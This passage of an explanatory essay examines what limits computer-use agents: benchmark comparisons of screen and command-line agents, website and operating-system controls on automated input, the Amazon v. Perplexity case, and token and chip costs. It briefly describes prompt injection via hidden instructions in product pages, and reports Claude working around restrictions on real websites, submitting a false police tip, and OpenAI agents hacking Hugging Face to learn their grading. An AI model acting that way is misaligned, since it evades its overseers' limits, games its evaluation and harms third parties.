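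Reading files directly doesn't prevent misunderstandings either. The researchers blamed faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction, for 38 of the 79 tasks that StateAct didn't fully complete. The checker passed 68 of the 76 flawed results it reviewed, mostly because it could confirm that a file existed but not that the numbers in it were right.

### When the ready-made commands run out

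The best case for the screen comes from an experiment that did not let agents combine it with the command line. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 440 tasks for 18 desktop applications, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet and the Chrome browser. Each task had the same goal, starting point and automatic check for screen agents and command-line agents. Screen agents could only look, click and type. Command-line agents could make changes only through ready-made commands for each application, and could not write their own code to edit the files.

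The best screen agent, running on GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent passed 48.2%, even though it used a newer model, GPT-5.5. When both kinds of agent used GPT-5.4, the scores were 59.1% and 24.3%. The best command-line agent was faster, averaging 188 seconds per task compared with the screen agent's 456.

The main weakness was the ready-made commands, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the points covered by the automatic checks. The researchers examined 80 of the command-line agent's failures and attributed about 94% to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. Results also varied widely with the software. The command-line agent passed every task in a game-building program but fewer than 10% in a graphics debugger, while the best screen agent passed between 43% and 88% across all twelve kinds of work.

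Zhou, Zhang and colleagues then repaired the commands, and the command-line agent's score rose to 69.3%, above the best screen agent. They used the automatic checks to decide what to repair, so they treat the new score as an upper limit. The screen agent got no comparable help. Still, the result shows that much of the original deficit came from the tools rather than the model.

Two other comparisons are harder to interpret. *OpenComputer* (2026) also found that screen agents passed more of the 343 tasks that allow both routes, while a command-line agent worked faster. To get those tasks, its researchers had to drop applications that an agent can't sensibly run from a command line. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues adapted their tasks from the same collection, so the two findings aren't independent.

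*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports the opposite for phones. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, in roughly half as many steps. However, the researchers chose the 45 tasks to favour commands. The screen agents also ran on fairly small open models, while the models behind the command-line agents included Claude Opus 4.7.

These results conflict with OpenGCUA's less than they seem to. The quality of ready-made commands depends on who wrote them, and an agent that has nothing else is stuck when one is missing. An agent that can write its own code can fill in for the missing command, and if it can also see the screen, it can use that when code fails. Developers have started to train agents to combine these methods. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes teaching a single agent to choose between clicks and commands, partly because a long series of clicks gives small errors more chances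 to build up.

### Software with no other way in

Many programs that people use at work have no API, as the Andreessen Horowitz essay pointed out. One participant in the Hacker News discussion gave the example of hotels, where head office often requires an old booking and billing system. Its maker can barely keep it running and has no incentive to maintain an API. Another participant asked whether a coding agent could write a program to read the screens instead. That might save tokens on repeated work, but the program would still have to use the screen.

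In *The case for GUI agents*, Simular, the company behind the Agent S3 experiments, says it still works on screen agents mainly because some software predates APIs and some companies deliberately block access to their data. Even so, it recommends using the command line where possible and the screen as a fallback. Reflex takes nearly the same position. *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown*, Reflex's second account of its test, calls screen agents "simply obsolete" for applications that a company builds for itself, but the best choice for people who have to use an application that gives agents no other means of access.

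So two companies with opposite products give nearly the same advice. They disagree about how much work will be left for the screen, which none of these experiments measures. The experiments show what an agent does when a researcher provides a command line or an API, but they don't show how often an employer or a vendor will provide one.

Some large software vendors are giving outside agents direct access to their systems. The market research firm IDC (2026) describes Salesforce doing this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. Salesforce would prefer customers to use its own agents, but IDC thinks the company expects outside agents to come anyway and wants to remain part of the work. Several makers of accounting and other back-office software have gone further and invited agents from any company.

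An API helps these vendors keep customers. The hotel system's maker has no such motive, but if its customers asked for an API, cheap AI programmers could make one affordable to build.

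## The case that permission, not computing power, sets the limit

Even if the maker of that old hotel system built an API and agents learned to use its screens perfectly, the hotel's head office could still forbid staff to connect an agent. The maker could rule out automated use in its licence, and the hotel's insurer could refuse to cover an agent's mistakes. A third view of what limits agents is that decisions like these will outlast the problems of cost and skill, because the reasons for them have little to do with how much agents cost to run.

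### Why adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, deciding to use those products, and the technology's spread through the economy. Invention can be fast, but the spread depends on how quickly people, organisations and institutions adapt, and earlier technologies of this importance took decades to spread.

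People who make this case cite electricity as a precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

Several of the limits they describe apply to computer-use agents. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to keep each round of real driving safe. Booking travel or answering customers is less dangerous, but mistakes still do enough harm that a company can't easily let an agent learn by trial and error on real customers. Much of what an agent needs to know about a workplace isn't written down, and companies may not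 want to share what is written down with an AI provider.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept Sutton's Bitter Lesson as a claim about methods, but write that it has "never been even close to true" of building products. Social media companies, for example, use general machine learning to choose which posts to show, but surround the model with as much as a million lines of hand-written code.

In a September 2025 post on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI systems come from outside those systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

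The comparison with electricity fits screen agents less well than it fits AI in general. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity, whereas screen agents appeal to employers because they require no rebuilding. The clerk's employer could in principle start using one next week, but it would still have to decide who checks the change to Ortiz's address, who answers for a wrong one, and whether the agent may use the clerk's password. A firm might settle those questions in a month or leave them for years, and we can't predict which from the history of electrification.

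Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised parts of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of adoption, but they criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking which institutions could be reformed to work faster. Even a critic, in *AI is not normal technology* (May 2026), thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, and objects mainly to calling such a technology "normal".

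The general argument gives a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that any particular refusal is permanent. To judge whether one is, we have to look at who or what refuses an agent and why.

### How a computer recognises simulated input

Operating systems and browsers already treat some simulated input differently from a person's, however skilled the agent that sends it.

On Windows, a program can add keystrokes and mouse clicks to the same stream that carries input from real devices. Microsoft explained on a developer blog in March 2025 that Windows treats this simulated input like real input, but marks it so that other software can detect it. The mark shows that software generated a keystroke, but not what the software was for. Assistive tools that type for people who can't use a keyboard also produce simulated input, so a program that rejected all of it would shut out some disabled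 people along with AI agents.

Windows also ranks running programs by privilege. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function*, a program may send simulated input only to programs of equal or lower rank. An agent with an ordinary user's rights therefore can't click inside a program running with administrator rights. Windows doesn't report that the ranking blocked the click, so the agent sees only a button that doesn't respond. The prompt that asks a user to approve system changes normally appears on a separate, secure screen that ordinary programs can't reach.

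Screen readers and similar tools need an exception, since their users must respond to those prompts too. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* describes a Windows permission for these tools, which is off by default. To get it, a program must be digitally signed and stored in a protected system folder. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) explains that these requirements exist because the permission bypasses the ranking. If the permission were easy to get, a malicious program could pose as a screen reader and approve its own requests.

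Browsers make a similar distinction inside web pages. A click that reaches a page carries a property called "isTrusted". MDN Web Docs' *Event: isTrusted*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, describes the property as true when a user's action caused the event and false when a script did. JetBrains' *isTrusted* defines it more exactly, as true when the browser itself generated the event, which can happen without a user's action. A website can use the property to spot a crude script, but not to prove that a person is there. Browsers also draw some prompts, such as a request to use the camera, outside the page, where the page's own scripts can't click "Allow".

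A company's IT department can decide how much an agent may do on the company's own computers. But a website belongs to someone else, and its owner wants to know who is visiting.

### Proving who is there

Early captchas asked visitors to read distorted letters, which people could then do better than software. The test was a barrier of skill, and better vision models have eroded it. Websites now rely more on other evidence, such as a visitor's device, network and past behaviour, which an agent doesn't change by getting better at recognising pictures.

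Logging in with a second factor requires proof that the visitor has a particular phone or security key. Making a model smarter doesn't give it that device. The account's owner has to be present to approve the login or decide to delegate the approval.

An agent can also identify itself. The simplest way is with the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request to name the software making the request. Any program can send any label, so this works only when the label is accurate.

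Digital signatures are harder to fake. The company that operates an agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. It signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. A valid signature identifies the company responsible for the agent, so the website can admit one company's agents, let another's read but not buy, and block a third's. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, works this way.

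A website can still refuse an agent that has a signature. An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so a company that expects a refusal has a reason not to identify its agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, faced this choice when it built an agent that could shop on Amazon.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI feature called the Assistant, which can find and buy products for the user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

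In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. It alleged that the Assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself and against Amazon's terms.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by carrying on after Amazon told it to stop. The order barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected. Customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but the judge held that only Amazon's permission counted.

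About a week later, two appeals judges suspended the order, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the case could be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. A second judge, John Hinderaker, said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a wire report on Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "access" as entering the computer system itself, and "whoever" as a person. It considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced", so it had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had entered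 Amazon's computers.

Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, the court held that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed it.

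This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the precedent that Chesney had followed, in which a company's own systems caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an AI browser. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

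Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They were assessing Amazon's chances of winning, and the main case continues. Courts elsewhere in the country can disagree. The outcome might differ for an agent that acts with more autonomy, or for a company whose servers contact the website directly.

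That last condition matters for the argument that agents will go around the screen. Perplexity was protected because everything passed through the customer's own computer. Many agents run in browsers on a provider's servers instead, and the fastest ones may skip the browser and request data directly. Both designs can save time and money, but neither works that way, so a developer may have a legal reason to choose the slower design that does.

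The ruling also leaves Amazon free to sue for breach of contract or under other civil laws. Ropes & Gray point to a precedent involving hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022, hiQ won its argument about the anti-hacking law in the same appeals court. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against the company.

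Amazon may find that route awkward, because enforcing its conditions on agents could mean acting against its own customers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that the conditions apply to Amazon users who deploy an agent, not to outside companies such as Perplexity.

The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let the Assistant in. Amazon can still try to detect and block it. The court took away one of Amazon's legal options, probably the most frightening because it carries criminal penalties, but left its technical and contractual defences in place.

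### Why owners refuse agents

Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising and its practice of steering shoppers towards more expensive products. Amazon said that agents "degraded" the shopping experience. Both claims could be true. A shop can earn money when people notice a sponsored product while looking for something else, and an agent sent to buy a particular kettle may ignore everything else. This gives shops a reason to refuse agents, and the reason gets stronger as agents get cheaper, because more customers will use them.

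Fraud is another reason. A thief with a list of stolen passwords can use software to try thousands of accounts and place orders from the ones that open. Shops look for behaviour that doesn't seem human, and an honest agent that hasn't identified itself can look much like the thief's software. Cheaper computing lowers the thief's costs as well as the customer's.

Prompt injection is a risk to the agent's user as well as to the website. A seller could hide instructions in a product page for any visiting agent to choose that product or send the customer's address somewhere else. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents together, as tokens, and has no completely reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the page's. The harm depends largely on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read pages may give a bad recommendation, but one that can also read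 email and make payments may give away private messages or money.

The formula for repeated attempts, used earlier to support the trend argument, also applies to attacks. Suppose a planted instruction works 1% of the time and attempts are independent. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model ten times as resistant lowers that to about 10%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts raises it to 63% again. Cheap models make it easier to write that many variations of the instruction. Better models will help only if their resistance improves faster than the number of attempts grows, and in the meantime a careful employer will limit what an agent can access.

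Permission also depends on who is liable when something goes wrong. The Ninth Circuit decided who "accesses" a website under two anti-hacking laws, but not who is responsible when an agent places a wrong order or leaks a file. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Such a rule would reassure employers, but it would also give AI companies a reason to restrict their agents. If employers are liable instead, they will hesitate to use agents.

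### When more capable agents bring tighter limits

In October 2026, Anthropic restricted its own agents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

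Anthropic builds the model, understands it better than any customer does, and has strong commercial reasons to want agents on the web, but it still decided to cut off their web access during tests. Its stated reason also counts against a simple version of the trend argument. Developers want an agent to find another way when a button doesn't work, but the same persistence causes trouble when the obstacle is a rule. An agent that gave up easily would have done less damage.

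The episode is limited evidence. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the false tip doesn't show that the most capable agents behave worst. The suspension applies to Anthropic's own evaluations, and its customers' agents can still go online.

In a more serious incident, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. The law firm Bristows notes in *Agentic AI* that this happened after the hearing in Amazon's case. The judges had called Amazon's argument about cybersecurity risks "weak", and Bristows wonders whether they would have thought differently had they known about the incident.

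Tighter limits imposed after an incident don't have to be permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, and a company that adopts those methods may feel able to restore access. But someone has to put them in place, and cheaper computing doesn't do that.

### Who wants agents let in

Users are already giving agents broad permissions. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them for more expensive plans in September.

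More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Those sign-ups are better evidence of interest than of regular use. In their 2025 post, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

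An agent needs permission from both the user and the website. A user gives it by connecting an account, but the website may still refuse, though it can lose sales by doing so. A shop that refuses agents risks few sales if 2% of its customers use them, but many more if 30% do and a competitor lets them in. Amazon can hold out longer than a small shop can. Cheaper and better agents can therefore lead to more permission by attracting more users, which is more plausible than the programmers' idea that blocking will stop working.

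Permission can also change quickly. Between March and August 2026, the courts barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon, suspended the ban and then lifted it. People who see permission as the limit are right that computing doesn't settle such questions, since none of those decisions depended on its price, but they can't assume that the answers will stay the same.

### Which refusals a better agent can change

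How much better AI will help depends on why agents are refused access. An employer who fears mistakes may relent when agents make fewer of them, but that gives a website that depends on advertising no reason to let them in.

| Barrier | Who can lift it | Likely effect of cheaper, better agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of reading or recognising pictures | Website owner | Agents learn to pass, and owners turn to other evidence |
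| Fear of mistakes or hidden instructions | User, employer or AI company | Weakens if agents earn trust, and grows after an incident |
| Second factor at login | Account holder | None on the check itself, though people may delegate approval to an agent they trust |
| Limits on simulated input | Whoever administers the computer | None on the rule itself, though a trusted agent may get more rights |
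| Loss of advertising income | Website owner | Grows as more customers use agents, unless refusing them costs more in lost sales |
| Terms that forbid agents | Website owner, or a court or legislature | None directly |

How much evidence an employer needs before trusting an agent depends on what could go wrong. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without an error, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. An employer that will accept one wrong address in 1,000 therefore needs to see about 3,000 address changes without an error. A clerk could check that many in 50 hours, at a minute each, so this requirement would not hold agents back for decades.

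For a mistake that the employer could tolerate only once in a million tasks, such as sending the whole customer list to a stranger, the same method would take three million checks, or 50,000 hours. The employer can't wait for that much evidence, especially if a new model replaces the old one every few months and the checks have to start again. The employer is more likely to let the agent edit addresses without letting it export the list.

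## Whether tasks done by agents are getting cheaper

An employer who trusts an agent to change addresses still has to pay for each change. The employer cares about the cost of a finished job, which can rise even while the price of a token falls. The trend argument assumes that the cost of a job falls every year, but its supporters usually point to falling token prices.

### What makes up the cost of a task

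The price per token depends on what the provider pays for chips, how many tokens it gets out of them, and how much it adds on top. Multiplied by the number of tokens, it gives the cost per task:

cost per task = *T* × (*h* × *k* ÷ *w*) × *m*

*T* is the number of tokens the task takes, and *h* is the hourly price of using a chip. *k* is the number of calculations the model does per token, and *w* is the number of useful calculations the chip does per hour. *m* is the provider's price divided by its computing cost.

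Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time. If the provider charges double its cost, the customer pays $4 per million tokens, and a task that takes 500,000 tokens costs $2. A year later the chip costs $2.80 an hour, better software lets it produce two million tokens an hour, and competition has cut the provider's mark-up from 100% to 50%. The price has fallen by almost half, to $2.10 per million tokens. But the customer now uses a newer model that reasons at greater length and takes a million tokens to do the same task, so the task costs $2.10, ten cents more than before.

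The computing needed per token depends mostly on the model's design. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, cutting the computing about 18-fold.

How much work a chip does in an hour depends on software as well as hardware. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote some of the low-level programs that run on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%. When OpenAI announced this saving in July, it left Sol's price unchanged but cut the price of Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. Three weeks later, it cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third as a promotion, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI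 GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

Du thinks mark-ups explain some of the largest price differences. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model launched at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for its o1, and Du infers that OpenAI was using its market power. This inference holds only if the two models cost about the same to run, but DeepSeek's may have needed less computing.

Tokens per task can vary more than any other factor. In Reflex's test, the same model used 45 times as many input tokens when it worked through the screen as when it used an API.

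### The price of a fixed level of skill

Most research on AI prices asks how fast a given test score gets cheaper. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this for six tests. It picked scores that well-known models had reached, looked for the cheapest model that matched each score at later dates, and fitted a trend line to the prices. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 had scored 33%. The cheapest ways to match or beat it were:

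| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI puts this decline at 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last rows gives about 27-fold a year. The trend line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. The price also fell unevenly, dropping more than 100-fold between November 2023 and May 2024 and then barely changing for seven months.

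Across the six tests, the declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data and cover short periods, and Epoch AI is less sure that they will continue. For example, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions cost $6.00 in June 2024 and $0.18 the following February, a 33-fold fall in under eight months, or about 260-fold a year if it had continued at that rate.

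These figures give the price of a token but not how many tokens a model uses, so a model that reasons at length before answering can look cheap and still be expensive to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) avoided this problem in *The Price of Progress* by collecting the cost of running whole benchmarks. They also found that the price of reaching a given score fell very fast on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

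They also tried to separate the causes. First they looked only at open models, which any company can host, so competition limits the mark-up. Then they divided out the fall in hardware prices, and whatever remained should come from better algorithms. For example, if the price of reaching a given score fell sixfold in a year among open models, and hardware became 1.5 times cheaper, better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of four.

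Du's March 2026 estimates are much lower. Du sorted 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. Prices for the cheapest models halved every 1.1 years, or fell about 1.9-fold a year. Prices for mid-priced models halved every 1.55 years, and those for flagship models showed almost no trend.

Epoch AI tracked prices at a fixed level of quality, while the models in each of Du's tiers get better every year. Du also defines the tiers partly by price, so a model that gets cheap enough moves to a lower tier and no longer brings down the average of the old one. Du's result for flagship models is still useful to people who always buy the best model available, because the price they pay per token has fallen little.

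The price customers pay per token depends on which models they choose. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) tracks actual spending, using data the firm sells to investors. The average price paid per token fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% in the first five months of 2026. Independent developers kept switching to cheaper models, but large companies moved towards more expensive ones, which held the average up even though it was getting cheaper to buy any given level of quality.

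None of these studies covers agents that operate a computer. The nearest figures come from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that Luna performed about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, Luna beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at an estimated cost nearly 99% lower. OpenAI lists that test under computer use in its launch results for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI chose the comparison, and it set its own cheapest model against one of a rival's most expensive. The cost per task has probably fallen more slowly for the average buyer.

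### Chips became more expensive

Chips did not get cheaper along with tokens. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip that many companies still use, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against real transactions. It also sells price data and helps arrange rentals, which gives it inside knowledge of the market but also a financial stake in it.

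The increase followed a long decline. According to the price history on SemiAnalysis's page *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, such contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023. In April 2026 they cost $2.10 to $2.70, so the increase had reversed only part of the decline. A broader index, which mixes contracts with short-term rentals, stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. Short-term rental prices can stay flat during a shortage, because providers tend to keep the listed price and run out. By February 2026, H100s were sold out for customers who wanted them without a contract.

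Chip rents rose partly because memory became more expensive. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some companies delayed or abandoned new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent. Demand was also growing, partly because agents use so many tokens. SemiAnalysis found in March that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and it expected rents to keep rising.

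If chips make up half of what a provider charges, a 38% rise in their price adds 19% to the bill. The address change for Ortiz, which cost 18 cents in the earlier example, would then cost about 21 cents. But the increase would take time to reach customers, because the largest AI companies rent most of their chips on four- or five-year contracts, and a jump in the price of one-year contracts affects only part of their costs.

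A chip with a higher hourly price can also make computing cheaper if it does enough extra work. SemiAnalysis put the newer B200 chip at $3.68 an hour in April 2026, about 30% more than the H100 on the same index. A provider saves money by switching if the B200 does more than 1.3 times as much work per hour, and SemiAnalysis says computing costs much less on that generation of chips.

OpenAI kept cutting prices throughout this period, with large reductions in July and August 2026 and again in the autumn, by which time its software had become more efficient. Expensive chips may have slowed the decline in prices, and YipitData's 6% figure covers the months when chip rents rose fastest. But better software and smaller models more than made up for the higher rents.

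### GPT-6 Astra and the 40% rule

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price of $4 and $20. If both models use the same mix of input and output, Astra is cheaper per task only when it uses fewer than 40% as many tokens as Sol. At Sol's regular price of $5 and $30, the break-even point is between 50% and 60%, depending on the mix.

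That target is hard to meet for the address change. The five calls to the model took 40,500 input tokens. By the same formula, three calls would take 20,700, or 51% of that, and two would take 12,600, or 31%. Astra would have to finish in two calls to beat Sol's promotional price, but an agent working by screenshot has to see three screens (the customer list, the record and the form). A stronger model can save more on long tasks, where a weaker one takes unnecessary steps.

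Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, measured both models in September at their highest reasoning settings. The table also includes a result that OpenAI reported for DeepSWE, a test of programming in real projects, cited in CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Test | Astra's cost per task compared with Sol's | Share of Sol's tokens this implies |
|---|---|---|
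| General index | about 60% more | 64% |
| Coding index | about 15% more | 46% |
| DeepSWE | about 32% less | 27% |

The last column divides the cost by 2.5, so it assumes the promotional price and an unchanged mix of tokens. That assumption fails on the coding index. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens and found that Astra used a third as many as Sol. By the 40% rule, Astra should have cost 17% less than Sol, but it cost 15% more.

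The most likely explanation is that Astra saved mostly cheap tokens. When an agent re-reads its history from a cache, each token costs a tenth of the normal input price. Suppose Sol re-reads 2.9 million tokens for $1.16 and writes 100,000 for $2.00, a total of $3.16. Astra re-reads 950,000 for $0.95 and writes 50,000 for $2.50, a total of $3.45. Astra uses a third as many tokens but costs 9% more, because it only halved the number it wrote.

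Astra's higher cost did come with higher scores, by six points on the general index and seven on the coding index. The size of the gain depends on the test. Willison noted at the time that, on earlier versions of both indexes, Astra cost about the same as Sol, only equalled it on the general index, and beat it by two points on the coding index. Using fewer steps can also hurt performance. On a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and did worse.

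OpenAI's launch results for on-screen work compare time, not cost. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and earned a partial score of 72.6%, while Sol took about 75 minutes and earned 65.7%. If both generate tokens at the same speed, Astra used roughly 53% as many tokens as Sol and cost a third more per task. These token and cost figures are only a guess, because part of the time is spent waiting for programs to respond.

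### Ten weeks later

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra, with cached input 60% cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that two earlier versions already cost the same.

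The cost per task fell by more than the price. According to OpenAI's results, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on another test, LifeVal, for about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes the savings partly to shorter output.

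*深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports a more modest result, in which tasks used 22% fewer tokens and the cost per task fell by nearly half. The 20% price cut and the 22% saving in tokens together account for a 38% fall in cost. The bigger discount on cached input probably explains the rest. If so, the discount would be especially valuable for agents that re-read a long history at every step.

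The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows most clearly that price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same per token for ordinary input and output, but OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. Fable's results leave out nine tasks on which a different model took over, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-fold difference in cost. Nearly all of the difference must come from the number and kind of tokens each model used.

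A newer model doesn't always use fewer tokens. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 89 cents and GPT-6 Astra's cost 63 cents, even though the newer model has a lower price per token. At the next setting down, the newer model's drawing cost 18 cents and the older one's cost 34 cents. These single drawings are weak evidence about averages, but they show that a user can lose the whole benefit of a price cut by choosing the wrong setting.

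For simple jobs, the choice of model matters more than any of this. If every model took the same 40,500 input and 1,000 output tokens to change Ortiz's address, without caching, the costs would be:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input and output) | Cost of one address change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | 46 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | 36 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 and $20 | 18 cents |
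| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | 9 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | half a cent |

A clerk who earns $24 an hour and takes a minute to make the change costs 40 cents. GPT-6 Astra would cost more than the clerk, while Luna would cost about a ninetieth as much, if it can do the job. Before the July price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million input tokens, and the price of Luna's tokens has since fallen tenfold. So the argument from falling prices looks strongest for routine work that a cheap model can already handle.

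### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

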